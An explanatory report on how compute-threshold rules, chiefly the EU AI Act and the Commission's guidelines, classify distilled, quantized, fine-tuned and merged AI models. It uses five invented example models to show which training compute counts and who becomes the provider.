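# How laws treat distilled, compressed and derivative AI models

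## How one model is made from another, and why the law has to classify the result

A derived AI model is made from another model instead of being trained from scratch. The practice is common. AI companies turn their flagship models into smaller ones that cost less to run, hobbyists compress published models to fit on a home computer, and firms train general-purpose models further on their own documents. Lawmakers in the European Union, the United States and China have begun to write rules for advanced AI models, and many of those rules apply to a model based on how much computation was used to train it. Derived models fit badly into such rules because much of the computation behind their abilities took place in another model's training run, sometimes at another company.

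### Weights, training and compute

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called weights or parameters, in a fixed arrangement called an architecture. To use it, a computer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and uses the weights to calculate a probability for every token that could come next. During training, the developer's computers set the weights by working through an enormous body of text, comparing the model's predictions with the token that actually follows, and adjusting each weight slightly to improve the prediction.

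A trained model is stored as a file of weights, and anyone who holds the file can copy it. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the top openly published models at about one terabyte. Making the file is the hard part, because a leading model may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train, while a handful of the same chips can run it afterwards.

"Compute" here means the total number of arithmetic operations, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). It is a total and not a speed. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100 chip, which performs about 1.9×10^20 operations if it runs for a week at its rated speed. Two rules of thumb cover nearly everything that follows:

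- training a model takes about 6 × parameters × tokens
- generating text with it takes about 2 × parameters × tokens

An appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, derives the number of operations per token for training a model and generating text. In the forward pass through the network, each weight requires two operations per token, one multiplication and one addition. Training also needs a backward pass to work out how each weight should change. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, bringing the total to six operations. Generating text needs only the forward pass, so training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* uses the same ratio.

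Both rules are approximations that leave out the operations relating the tokens of a text to one another, which typically make up less than a tenth of the total in the models the GPT-3 paper examined. For "mixture-of-experts" models, which use only some of their weights for any one token, the calculation should count only the active weights, according to *Estimation*, the research group Epoch AI's guide to its database of models.

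### How developers make one model from another

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. In its simplest form, the outputs are written text. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek collected 800,000 samples generated with its reasoning model R1 and trained six smaller published models from the Qwen and Llama families on them. This method doesn't require access to the teacher's weights, only its answers, which a paying customer can get. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, notes that distillation today is often just a way of making synthetic training data. The student inherits whatever knowledge and habits appear in the text, but none of the teacher's weights. The new compute goes into training the student, which takes six operations per parameter per token, and generating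 the teacher's text, which takes two.

A student can also train on the teacher's probabilities. Suppose a training text runs "the patient has a fever and a", and the next word is "cough". Ordinary training supplies that one word. A teacher supplies a whole list, with perhaps 60% on "cough", 15% on "headache" and almost nothing on "bicycle", and the student has far more to go on. Lu and Liu (2026), in *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, set out the usual recipe, in which the quantity to minimise is

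(1 − α) × (error on the real next token) + α × (distance from the teacher's probabilities)

with α between 0 and 1 fixing how closely the student follows the teacher. Google trained smaller models on a larger model's probabilities for its open-weight Gemma family, as *Gemma 2* (2024) explains. The teacher has to run once over every training token, so its bill is again about 2 × parameters × tokens. Many commercial services do not expose the probabilities, as *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) points out, which makes this mostly a method for a company's own models or for ones whose weights it can download.

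Quantization stores each of a model's weights less precisely without changing the model's structure. Developers commonly store weights as 16-bit numbers, and reducing them to 4 bits shrinks the file to about a quarter of its size. Each weight can then take only 16 values, usually with a scaling factor shared across a small block of weights. The conversion needs little or no training, and the compressed model loses some quality but keeps nearly all of the original's abilities and faults.

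Pruning removes weights from a model, from single connections up to whole layers. This reduces accuracy, which the developer usually restores with further training. *Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (2026) prunes in steps and uses distillation to recover the lost accuracy. The resulting model keeps a subset of the original weights, somewhat adjusted, and the new compute is the amount used for retraining.

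Merging takes the least computation of all these methods. A developer takes two or more versions of the same base model, each with different further training, and averages their weights or combines them with a more elaborate formula. The merged model can combine skills from all of them. Averaging two models of 500 billion parameters takes around 10^12 operations, a tiny fraction of what a training run requires.

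Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model's weights. It starts from a complete copy, so the new model keeps everything the developer does not train away. It usually takes little compute compared with the original pre-training. Heim and Koessler give about 1% as normal and about 14% as the largest case they knew of, apart from one small robotics model. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, Pistillo and Villalobos (2025) put the share typically below 1% and sometimes below 0.01%. They add that fine-tuning can do a lot for narrow tasks such as mathematics but usually does little for general ability. These figures predate the largest reinforcement-learning runs, and the share is probably higher now for flagship models.

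### Why legislators measure compute

A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a law applies or regulators presume that a model is highly capable. The EU's AI Act sets one at 10^25 FLOP, and the frontier-model laws of California, New York and Illinois use 10^26 operations. The largest known training run that Epoch AI listed in mid-2026, Grok 4's, used about 5×10^26 FLOP.

Lawmakers use compute as a stand-in for what a model can do and what harm might follow, and the case for doing so is mostly practical. Heim and Koessler, who defend thresholds, point out that a developer can estimate the figure before training starts, from the model's design and the amount of data, and that a company about to commit tens of thousands of chips makes this estimate anyway. The drafters of the EU Act reason similarly in a recital that Pistillo and Villalobos quote: developers allocate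 chips in advance and can therefore know before the run ends whether a model will cross the threshold. A cloud provider can also check the total without seeing the model's design or data. Compute also tracks cost. At 2024 prices, Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million in chip time and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so a high threshold excludes universities and small firms. A score on a capability test has few of these advantages, since it exists only once there is a model to test, and a developer may be able to lower the score without making the model much weaker.

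In practice, compute is hard to measure. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) notes that companies do not always disclose, or even track, the exact compute they used. Epoch AI gives even its most confident estimates a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction.

Compute is also an indirect measure of danger. More compute goes with smaller prediction errors, smaller errors with greater ability, and greater ability with greater risk, but Heim and Koessler concede that none of these links is tight. They therefore want thresholds to serve only as a first filter, after which a developer's obligations would depend on tests of the model. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a harsher verdict from the researcher Sara Hooker, that fixed thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk".

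A developer who trains a model on text written by a much stronger model can use less compute without getting a weaker result. Such derived models are an exception to Heim and Koessler's argument that compute thresholds are hard to evade. They argue that, for a given architecture and training method, using less compute produces a weaker model, which is plausible as long as all developers train on similar data.

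DeepSeek's researchers compared distillation with reinforcement learning fairly directly. They trained a published model of 32 billion parameters through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, a method in which the model tries problems and is rewarded for correct answers. It then solved 47.0% of the problems on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. A model of the same size and family trained instead on R1's written answers solved 72.6%. This distilled model also led on the other three benchmarks, and the researchers concluded that reinforcement learning on small models demands enormous computing power and may still fall short of distillation. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports the same pattern for reasoning models more widely. Creating the data also took little of the computing. DeepSeek counts 5,000 chip-hours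 for creating its fine-tuning datasets, out of 147,000 for the whole R1 project, excluding the pre-training of the base model.

Google sells distilled models. In *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents*, it attributed the abilities of Gemini 1.5 Flash to distillation from the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Toner describes the whole Flash series as distilled. By September 2026, Google was presenting Gemini 3.8 Flash as level with larger models from its rivals on some benchmarks, according to *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026).

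A distilled model also depends on the compute used to train its teacher. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues, 2025) found that a developer who would have to train a teacher for a single student does better to train the small model in the ordinary way. Distillation is worthwhile when the teacher already exists or has other uses, so that its training compute is accounted for separately. A legal threshold that counts only the compute used to train the student therefore omits the teacher's.

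A student model differs from its teacher in more than size. Toner told the Senate committee that distillation cannot steal a model wholesale, since it only speeds up or replaces some phases of training. A bigger teacher also does not reliably make a better student. Lu and Liu trained a model of 1.7 billion parameters with 24 different teachers. One teacher that was smaller than the student and had been trained on less text still raised the student's average accuracy on downstream tests by 1.3%. Among the teachers with the most training, the one with 8 billion parameters raised it by 2.8%, while the one no larger than the student raised it by 4.3%. These models are far smaller than the ones that worry legislators, but the results suggest that a teacher's compute is not a reliable guide to its student's ability.

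### Three questions for every law

A lawmaker who wants to deal with derived models has to settle three things, whether or not the text of the law mentions them.

1. **What compute counts?** The candidates are the derived model's own training, the compute the teacher spent writing data for it, and the teacher's original training. Even record-keepers have to choose. Epoch AI includes the training of a pre-trained base model in a model's total and lists fine-tuning in a separate column.
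2. **Is the result a new model?** If it is, it may need its own tests, documents and registration. If it is only a version of the old one, the original's paperwork may cover it. A 4-bit copy and a distilled student sit at opposite ends here, since one has all of the original's weights in rounded form and the other may have none.
3. **Who is responsible?** It could be the company that trained the original, the one that changed it, or both. The numbers make this awkward. At the end of 2024, by Pistillo and Villalobos's count, the model-sharing site Hugging Face carried more than 80,000 fine-tuned or otherwise modified versions of Meta's Llama alone.

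### Five invented models

This report uses the same five invented models, with fixed numbers, for each law so that the answers can be compared. Their names are capitalized to distinguish them from teacher and student models in general.

**Teacher** is a flagship model with 500 billion parameters, all active for every token, and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens. By the first rule of thumb, training took 6 × (5×10^11) × (4×10^13), or 1.2×10^26 FLOP. At Heim and Koessler's prices, the chip time would cost about $84 million.

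**Student** comes from the same company. It has 20 billion parameters and trained on 10 trillion tokens, all of which Teacher wrote. Its own training took 1.2×10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of Teacher's. But Teacher needed 2 × (5×10^11) × 10^13 operations to write the data, or about 1.0×10^25, more than eight times what the training itself took. That lopsidedness is general. When a teacher writes all of a student's text and the student reads it once, the writing costs more than the training as soon as the teacher is over three times the student's size. (A real bill would run higher, because developers throw away some of what a teacher writes and have to pay for it anyway.)

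**Compressed copy** is Teacher stored at 4 bits per weight, which shrinks the file from about a terabyte to about 250 gigabytes. It involves almost no new training.

**Outside fine-tune** was made by another company, which trained Teacher's weights further with 5×10^24 FLOP, enough for about 1.7 trillion tokens. That compute is roughly 4% of what the original training used, above the usual 1% but below the 14% at the top of Heim and Koessler's range.

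**Outside student** belongs to a rival. It has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3×10^24 FLOP. About 0.3% of those tokens, 50 billion, were Teacher's output, which the rival bought. Generating them took about 5×10^22 FLOP.

| Model | Maker | Parameters | Its own new training (FLOP) | Teacher's writing (FLOP) | Total with Teacher's original training (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
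| Teacher | First company | 500 billion | 1.2×10^26 | none | 1.2×10^26 |
| Student | First company | 20 billion | 1.2×10^24 | 1.0×10^25 | 1.31×10^26 |
| Compressed copy | Any holder of the weights | 500 billion | almost none | none | 1.2×10^26 |
| Outside fine-tune | Another company | 500 billion | 5×10^24 | none | 1.25×10^26 |
| Outside student | A rival | 70 billion | 6.3×10^24 | 5×10^22 | 1.26×10^26 |

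Student's compute is 1.2×10^24, 1.12×10^25 or 1.31×10^26 FLOP, depending on which columns are added, a more than hundredfold range for the same file. In the last column, Outside student also has almost the same figure as Outside fine-tune, although the first used only a small amount of bought text and the second contains all of Teacher. The company behind Outside fine-tune must have had Teacher's weights, either because they are public or because it licensed them, and some rules depend on which.

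## The EU AI Act: which compute counts when one model trains another

The European Union's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models in two tiers. Anyone who puts such a model on the EU market must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, report incidents and secure the model against theft. A model belongs in the upper tier if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. That is hard to judge before training ends, so Article 51(2) presumes that a model has such capabilities if the cumulative computation used for its training exceeds 10^25 FLOP.

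Teacher's training compute is twelve times that threshold. Student's own training took only 1.2×10^24 FLOP, so whether it also crosses the threshold depends on how "cumulative" is interpreted.

According to Recital 111, in the Act's preamble, the cumulative amount includes the computation for everything a developer does before release that is "intended to enhance the capabilities" of the model. The recital gives three examples: pre-training, fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. The drafters therefore decided that some of a teacher model's computation counts towards its student's total, but they didn't settle how much. A recital only guides the reading of a law's articles.

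Annex A.1 of the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) sets out which compute developers should count. The guidelines do not bind providers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said it will base its enforcement on them. It approved the text in July 2025, and in May 2026 its web page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), still listed that version and no revision. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 2026, probably by mistake, since the main criterion it describes is the one from 2025.

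### Two thresholds and two ways of counting

The guidelines also set a lower threshold that is not in the Act. The Act defines a general-purpose model loosely, by its "significant generality" and its ability to do many different tasks well. To give developers a criterion they can check, the Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training compute exceeds 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or can generate images or video from text. This is roughly the compute used to train a model of one billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission allows exceptions. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech is outside the category, and a model below the threshold is inside it if it is unusually versatile.

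"Training compute" has a different meaning for each threshold. For the 10^23 test, a developer counts only the compute that contributed directly to updating the model's parameters. For the 10^25 test, the developer counts the full cumulative amount. By the first measure, Student's total is 1.2×10^24 FLOP and Outside student's is 6.3×10^24, so both are general-purpose models regardless of Teacher's compute.

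The two counts can give an odd result for very small models. Suppose Teacher wrote the same 10 trillion tokens for a student of 1 billion parameters. Updating that student's parameters would take 6×10^22 FLOP, which is below 10^23, but its cumulative total would be just over 10^25. Because the systemic-risk rules apply only to general-purpose models, a developer who relied on the 10^23 criterion could conclude that the model is in neither tier, although its total is above the upper threshold. The Commission could answer that the model is an exception to that criterion, but it would have to show this from the model's capabilities.

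### What a developer has to add up

Annex A.1 starts with the general rule that providers should count "all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". Taken literally, this would include Teacher's entire training run, since all of Student's capabilities came from Teacher. The specific rules that follow are narrower, and the total depends mostly on whether the new model received text or weights from the old one.

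If a developer trains a model on synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, the forward passes that produced the data count toward the model's training compute. As a rule of thumb, generating text takes two operations per parameter of the teacher for every token. The compute used to generate text that the developer later discarded counts too. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count all 100, because finding the 10 required them. Experiments in generating data do not count if they fail altogether and the developer discards the results. The two cases could be hard to tell apart, because a developer who generates a trillion tokens, finds most of them useless and keeps a few has arguably both selected the best samples and run a failed experiment.

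Compute spent generating publicly accessible synthetic data need not count. The Commission's reason is that such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public data. This makes sense for a developer who collects web text partly written by chatbots, but much less sense for one who generated and published the data and so knows it is synthetic. The exemption does not depend on who made the data. However, recital 111 does not distinguish between public and private data, so a court that gave weight to the recital might not accept the exemption for a developer who published its own synthetic data.

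If a developer merges or averages existing weights, or uses them as the starting point for a new model, the compute that trained those weights counts toward the new model's total. Outside fine-tune's total is therefore Teacher's 1.2×10^26 FLOP plus its own 5×10^24. Compressed copy is slightly less certain because Annex A.1 doesn't mention quantization, but its weights are Teacher's weights, rounded, and no plausible reading of the rule would exclude the compute that trained them. Two fine-tuned versions of one base model share most of their training history, and the Commission doesn't specify whether the base model's compute counts once or twice when a developer averages them. Counting it once seems right, since the computation happened only once.

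The most important rule for distillation lets developers leave out "compute used to train parent model(s) used in distillation". They can also leave out compute used for training reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), for evaluations that do not improve the model, and for research that helps only by teaching the researchers something. So the developer counts the compute Teacher used to generate Student's training data, but can leave out the compute used to train Teacher.

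This exclusion can conflict with the rule on weights. When a developer prunes a large model and repairs the result by distillation, the large model is both the source of the weights and the teacher. If the first company had made Student this way, the rule on weights would count Teacher's training compute and the exclusion would leave it out. The exclusion probably means that acting as a teacher adds no training compute, while compute that comes in with the weights still counts. It applies "whether or not the parent model coincides with the concerned model", so it covers a model that acts as its own teacher, and the Commission can hardly have meant that such a model's own pre-training stops counting once it learns from its own outputs. On that reading, the total for a pruned and distilled Student would be 1.31×10^26 FLOP.

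There are decent practical reasons not to count the compute used to train the parent model. A company that buys text generated by a rival's model usually can't find out how much compute went into training that model. If the parent is on the EU market, its provider has its own obligations. And a rule that counted the parent's full compute toward every student would cover models that had learned very little from the parent.

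The exclusion is harder to justify when a company trains a very large model only to teach smaller ones and never sells it. That training seems to fit the recital's phrase "intended to enhance the capabilities" of the students, but the Commission makes no exception for it. The company might have to comply with the Act for the teacher anyway. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model used only internally is still on the market if the internal process is essential for offering a product or service to others. Using the teacher to write a product's training data arguably qualifies.

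### Student is over the line and Outside student is under it

Training Student took 1.2×10^24 FLOP and generating text with Teacher took 1.0×10^25 FLOP, for a total of about 1.12×10^25 FLOP, which is 12% above the threshold. The 1.2×10^26 FLOP used to train Teacher, more than ten times that total, is not counted.

Generating one token with Teacher and training Student on it takes 1.12×10^12 operations, so the total reaches 10^25 at about 8.9 trillion tokens. This assumes that Teacher's developer keeps every token. If it kept only one in ten, Student would cross the threshold after training on slightly less than 1 trillion tokens.

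If the company published the 10 trillion tokens, the 1.0×10^25 FLOP would no longer count and Student would fall to 1.2×10^24 FLOP, far below the threshold, even though its weights and abilities would be the same. Publishing them would give rivals a huge training set written by the company's best model, which is a strong commercial reason not to do it. But a company that publishes its models' weights anyway might mind less. It also has more to lose by staying above the threshold, because providers of open-source models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless the model has systemic risk.

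Student's total also depends heavily on Teacher's design. If Teacher had 440 billion parameters or fewer, Student's total for the same 10 trillion tokens would be at or below 10^25 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts Teacher that used only 50 billion of its parameters for each token would need 1.0×10^24 FLOP to write the tokens, and Student's total would be 2.2×10^24. Many large models now have this design, so real students trained on the same amount of text will often be well under the 10^25 line.

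The teacher's share of the compute can be small, as it was for DeepSeek's distilled models. DeepSeek reported using 5,000 chip-hours to create its fine-tuning datasets. The Commission lets developers estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the fraction of that speed in use. One of its examples assumes an Nvidia H100 chip running at half its peak of just under 10^15 operations a second. If DeepSeek's chips ran at about that speed, creating the data took some 9×10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the threshold. The students started from published Qwen and Llama weights, so the compute used to train those weights would also count and would make up nearly all of the total.

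Outside student comes to 6.35×10^24 FLOP: 6.3×10^24 for its own training and 5×10^22 for generating the 50 billion tokens that the rival bought. The rival doesn't know how many parameters Teacher has, but even a guess ten times too high would raise the total to only 6.8×10^24. A model that reasons at length raises a similar problem, because the buyer may see only the answer and not the reasoning tokens generated on the seller's chips. Ten hidden tokens for every visible one would bring Outside student to about 6.9×10^24. To reach 10^25 with the same amount of training text, about a quarter of that text, or 3.7 trillion tokens, would have to come from Teacher.

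| Model | Compute that updated its parameters (10^23 test) | Cumulative compute (10^25 test) | Above 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| Student | 1.2×10^24 | 1.12×10^25 | Yes |
| Student, with its training data published | 1.2×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 | No |
| Compressed copy | 1.2×10^26 | 1.2×10^26 | Yes |
| Outside fine-tune | 1.25×10^26 | 1.25×10^26 | Yes |
| Outside student | 6.3×10^24 | 6.35×10^24 | No |

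When the total exceeds 10^25, who has to comply depends on who modified the model and how much compute the modification took. The Commission treats what a provider develops from its own pre-trained model as the same model. It normally makes an outside modifier responsible only if the modification took more than a third of the original's compute.

Two measurement rules in the next part of the annex affect close cases like Student. The first is that all operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. If the first company had Compressed copy write Student's data instead of the full Teacher, the work would cost less to run, but the count would stay at 1.0×10^25. The second is that the Commission accepts any estimation method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. Providers can't simply subtract 30%, but a company that sincerely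 estimated Student's compute at 8.7×10^24 FLOP would be within the margin, and that estimate would put Student below the threshold.

A provider should estimate the cumulative compute before the large pre-training run starts and notify the Commission within two weeks if the estimate exceeds the threshold. Student's estimate should include the compute Teacher will use to generate text for it. With the notification, the company can argue that Student is not among the most advanced models despite its total. The company has the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results, along with details such as the model's size and training methods. The Commission will consider how far the compute exceeds the threshold, which helps a model that is only 12% over. It won't accept the argument that safeguards have made a highly capable model safe, and the duties apply while it decides.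 A 20-billion-parameter student would often have a reasonable case, depending on how much capability it gained from Teacher.

### When the teacher supplies only probabilities

When a student model learns from its teacher's probabilities, as Google's smaller Gemma models did, the training text can be ordinary human writing. Annex A.1 has no rule for this case. The rule on synthetic data covers passes that "generate the data", but here the text already exists.

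The compute used for Teacher's passes probably counts. The exclusion for distillation covers only the compute used to train the parent, not the compute used to run it. The general rule covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, and the Commission adds that developers should in particular include anything "directly contributing to parameter updates". Teacher's passes contribute directly, because the probabilities they produce are used to calculate the error that determines how Student's weights change. The annex does not claim that its examples are complete, so a developer would have a fairly weak argument that the passes are excluded because the Commission wrote a rule for synthetic text and none for probabilities.

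If Teacher's passes count, a Student trained on Teacher's probabilities for 10 trillion tokens of existing text has the same total as before, 1.12×10^25 FLOP. Publishing the text would not lower that total, because the compute was used to calculate the probabilities, not to generate the text.

The same reading would also affect the lower threshold, where only compute that directly updates parameters counts. The student with 1 billion parameters fell below 10^23 FLOP when it learned from Teacher's text. If it learned from Teacher's probabilities instead, the 1.0×10^25 FLOP of Teacher's passes would arguably count too and make the student a general-purpose model. The Commission probably did not intend this difference.

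### DLA Piper's reading

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines differently in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025). It says developers of distilled or quantized versions of a model trained with more than 10^23 FLOP must take into account the compute used for the original. On this reading, a smaller variant would be a general-purpose model whenever the original was.

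This is right, or very nearly, for quantized versions, because the original training determined the weights and rounding them doesn't undo it. For distilled versions it contradicts the annex, which lets developers leave out the training compute of parent models. The narrow count for the 10^23 test also excludes the teacher's training compute if the student starts from fresh weights, because that training never updated any of the student's parameters.

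DLA Piper's conclusion may still hold for a company's own variants, but for a different reason. The Commission takes a broad view of what counts as one model, and it mentions distillation when explaining why. The disagreement also rarely matters at the 10^23 threshold, because any distilled model of moderate size reaches it through its own training compute alone. Student, for example, used twelve times the required amount.

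DLA Piper discusses the lower threshold in this passage, but the same method would matter a great deal at the upper threshold of 10^25 FLOP. It would give totals of 1.31×10^26 FLOP for Student and 1.26×10^26 for Outside student. The rival would then face the systemic-risk rules because it had bought 0.3% of its training text from Teacher's developer, a result that the text of the annex does not support.

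### What changed from the April 2025 draft

The Commission's AI Office published a working document, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines*, in April 2025, and several of the counting rules changed before July.

The draft counted the compute used to generate all synthetic data, whether or not the data was public. A Student trained on published data would have stayed at 1.12×10^25 FLOP, so only the final version lets a developer get below the threshold by publishing the data. The draft also addressed developers who use other companies' models. It acknowledged that a buyer may not know how much compute went into generating the data, or how much data the seller rejected, and it allowed reasonable estimates if the buyer documented the method. The final annex has no such passage on bought data, but its general rules on estimation address many of the same issues.

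The draft did not exclude the compute used to train a teacher model, but the AI Office may not have intended to count it. The draft counted only activities that were part of a model's training or fed directly into it, and a teacher's own training feeds into the student's only through the data the teacher later generates. A developer could have argued either way until the July text settled the point in developers' favour.

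Other rules changed less. The draft already counted the compute used to train reused weights, and it already counted operations equally at any precision. Under the draft, the AI Office would have presumed an approximation valid if it changed the result by less than 5%. The final guidelines replace this with the 30% margin, which matters for Student because a 5% error could not have taken it below 10^25. Under the draft, developers would have estimated only the pre-training compute before the run began and monitored the rest later. In July the Commission asked for the cumulative estimate at the start instead. *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two texts by the law firm Orrick, likewise notes that the final version made notification before training is complete explicit.

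The threshold for general-purpose models rose from 10^22 FLOP in April to 10^23 in July. The AI Office had based the lower figure partly on small models from academic groups and research non-profits, which the Commission decided were unrepresentative of what the Act should cover. Both documents give the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5×10^22 FLOP to train, which is above the April threshold but below the July one. The April presumption already covered only models that generate text or images, although Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* describes the condition about types of output as new in July. The Commission widened that condition in July to include speech and video.

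### The argument over 10^25

Article 51(3) lets the European Commission change the upper threshold without reopening the Act. It can do so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, so that the figure keeps up with the state of the art. The Commission writes in its *General FAQ* that it must do this when technological developments make it necessary.

Pressure to update the threshold began early in 2025, after DeepSeek released a strong model that reportedly took much less compute to train than its American competitors. Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review* reported that EU policymakers were considering an update. In July, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025, for the regulatory news service MLex) reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies.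 The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. The Commission was to brief member states on its plans in September.

The question was still undecided the following spring. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reports that an internal note from February 2026 made a review of the compute threshold one of the year's priorities and gave the criteria for systemic risk a lower priority. In April, Bertuzzi wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) that tens of models would probably pass the 10^25 threshold in the coming months and that the Commission had not committed to updating it. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July, does not seem to have changed the threshold, since Mayer Brown's summary lists no such change.

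The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on AI models on 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026). There was no sign of a new figure by then. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but they may not come soon for borderline cases like Student. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, the AI Office has mostly relied on technical discussions with companies and expects to use its formal powers when those fail.

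France and Germany complain that the threshold catches too many models, while other critics worry about the models it misses. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) listed distillation, greater efficiency and reinforcement learning among the developments that undermine compute thresholds. *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), by the think tank CERRE, similarly warned that training compute may quickly become a poor proxy for risk as distillation, fine-tuning and small specialised models improve.

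Raising the threshold would address the first complaint but make the second worse. An increase of more than about 12% would put Student below the threshold, while Teacher, Compressed copy and Outside fine-tune would stay above it even at 10^26. Distilled models would be among the first to fall below it because the Commission doesn't count most of the compute behind their abilities. The Commission could still designate such a model based on its capabilities, but someone would first have to notice and assess it.

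The Commission could also change which compute counts. It says it may revise its list of exclusions as technology evolves, and it can amend the guidelines without a delegated act. If it limited the public-data exemption to data the developer had not generated itself, Student would stay above 10^25 even after its maker published the training set, and the Commission would not have to change the threshold.

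## The EU AI Act: when a changed model is a new model, and who becomes its provider

The AI Act puts its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, meaning whoever develops the model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. But companies keep changing models after release, both their own and other companies'. Recital 97 states that developers may modify or fine-tune models "into new models", but no article of the Act defines when a changed model counts as new, or when the person who changed it becomes a provider.

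The European Commission filled the gap with two rules in its July 2025 guidelines. If the original provider changes a model, the result counts as the same model, however much compute the change takes, unless the provider starts again with a new pre-training run. If another company changes the model, that company becomes the provider of the modified version when the change is significant, which the Commission judges mainly by the compute used.

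### Changes by the original provider

The Commission acknowledges that it is hard to tell where one model ends and the next begins, because providers develop models step by step with techniques such as distillation, quantization and merging. It therefore reads the word "model" broadly. A model's lifecycle begins with its "large pre-training run", which uses a large amount of data to build the model's general capabilities. Anything the provider later develops from that run, or has someone else develop on its behalf, is part of the same model, both before and after release. For example, if the first company makes Compressed copy, it is legally the same model as Teacher.

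The rule has these consequences for the provider's paperwork and testing:

- The provider writes technical documentation for each model and keeps it up to date throughout the lifecycle.
- One copyright policy can cover all of the provider's models.
- Each model needs a public summary of its training data. Clifford Chance's *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025) explains that a provider who trains a model on more data must update the summary every six months, or sooner if the change is significant.
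- For a model with systemic risk, the provider assesses and reduces risks continuously, with fuller assessments at regular intervals and before key decisions. It can develop some safeguards once and apply them to all its models.

A new version therefore doesn't escape the rules by being part of an old model. The provider has to bring the existing documents and risk assessment up to date instead of starting new ones. (The EU's code of practice separately allows lighter testing for models similar to one already assessed.)

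The Commission gives its reasons in a later set of answers on its AI Act Service Desk website. Providers often make small changes after release, but they also retrain models heavily and sell the result under a new name. The Commission writes that it doesn't yet have a good way to separate significant changes from minor ones, so "for now" it treats every version from one provider's pre-training run as one model. It says this is for legal certainty, but that certainty is mostly for the provider, since the Commission concedes that telling whether a release is a new model may require unpublished details of its training.

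This affects deadlines, because models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 don't have to comply until 2 August 2027. The Commission accepts that a version released now may still qualify for the later deadline. If the first company had launched Teacher in July 2025, it could retrain it heavily, release the result under a new name in December 2026 and still have eight months to comply. On Clifford Chance's reading, another company that significantly changed the same model would have to comply at once for its modified version.

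The lifecycle rule also sets no upper limit on how much further training the first company can do. The company could use another 1.2×10^26 FLOP on reinforcement learning, doubling Teacher's training compute, and the result would still count as the same model.

### Is Student part of Teacher?

The same company made Student after Teacher's pre-training run. The hardest question the lifecycle rule raises for distillation is whether that makes Student a later stage of Teacher or a separate model.

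There is a decent case that Student is part of Teacher. The Commission lists distillation among the techniques providers use to develop a model, and it adopts its broad reading because of those techniques. Student is also a "subsequent development" downstream of Teacher's run, in the ordinary sense of the words. On the Service Desk, the Commission refers to versions "descended from" a pre-training run, which could describe a model that learned everything it knows from Teacher. Assessing the two together would also make sense, since Student may have acquired Teacher's dangerous knowledge.

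However, the company pre-trained Student from fresh weights on 10 trillion tokens, and this run built all of Student's general capabilities. The run fits the Commission's definition of a large pre-training run, which has no minimum size and no condition about who or what wrote the data. Clifford Chance reads the guidelines to mean that a new large pre-training run creates a new model even when the provider is the same.

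The counting rules also support this reading, though less clearly. If a student distilled from its maker's own teacher always counted as part of the same model, the exclusion for the parent's training compute would be largely unnecessary for in-house distillation, because the teacher's training would already belong to that model. However, the exclusion also covers a model that acts as its own teacher, so the Commission did consider that teacher and student might be one model.

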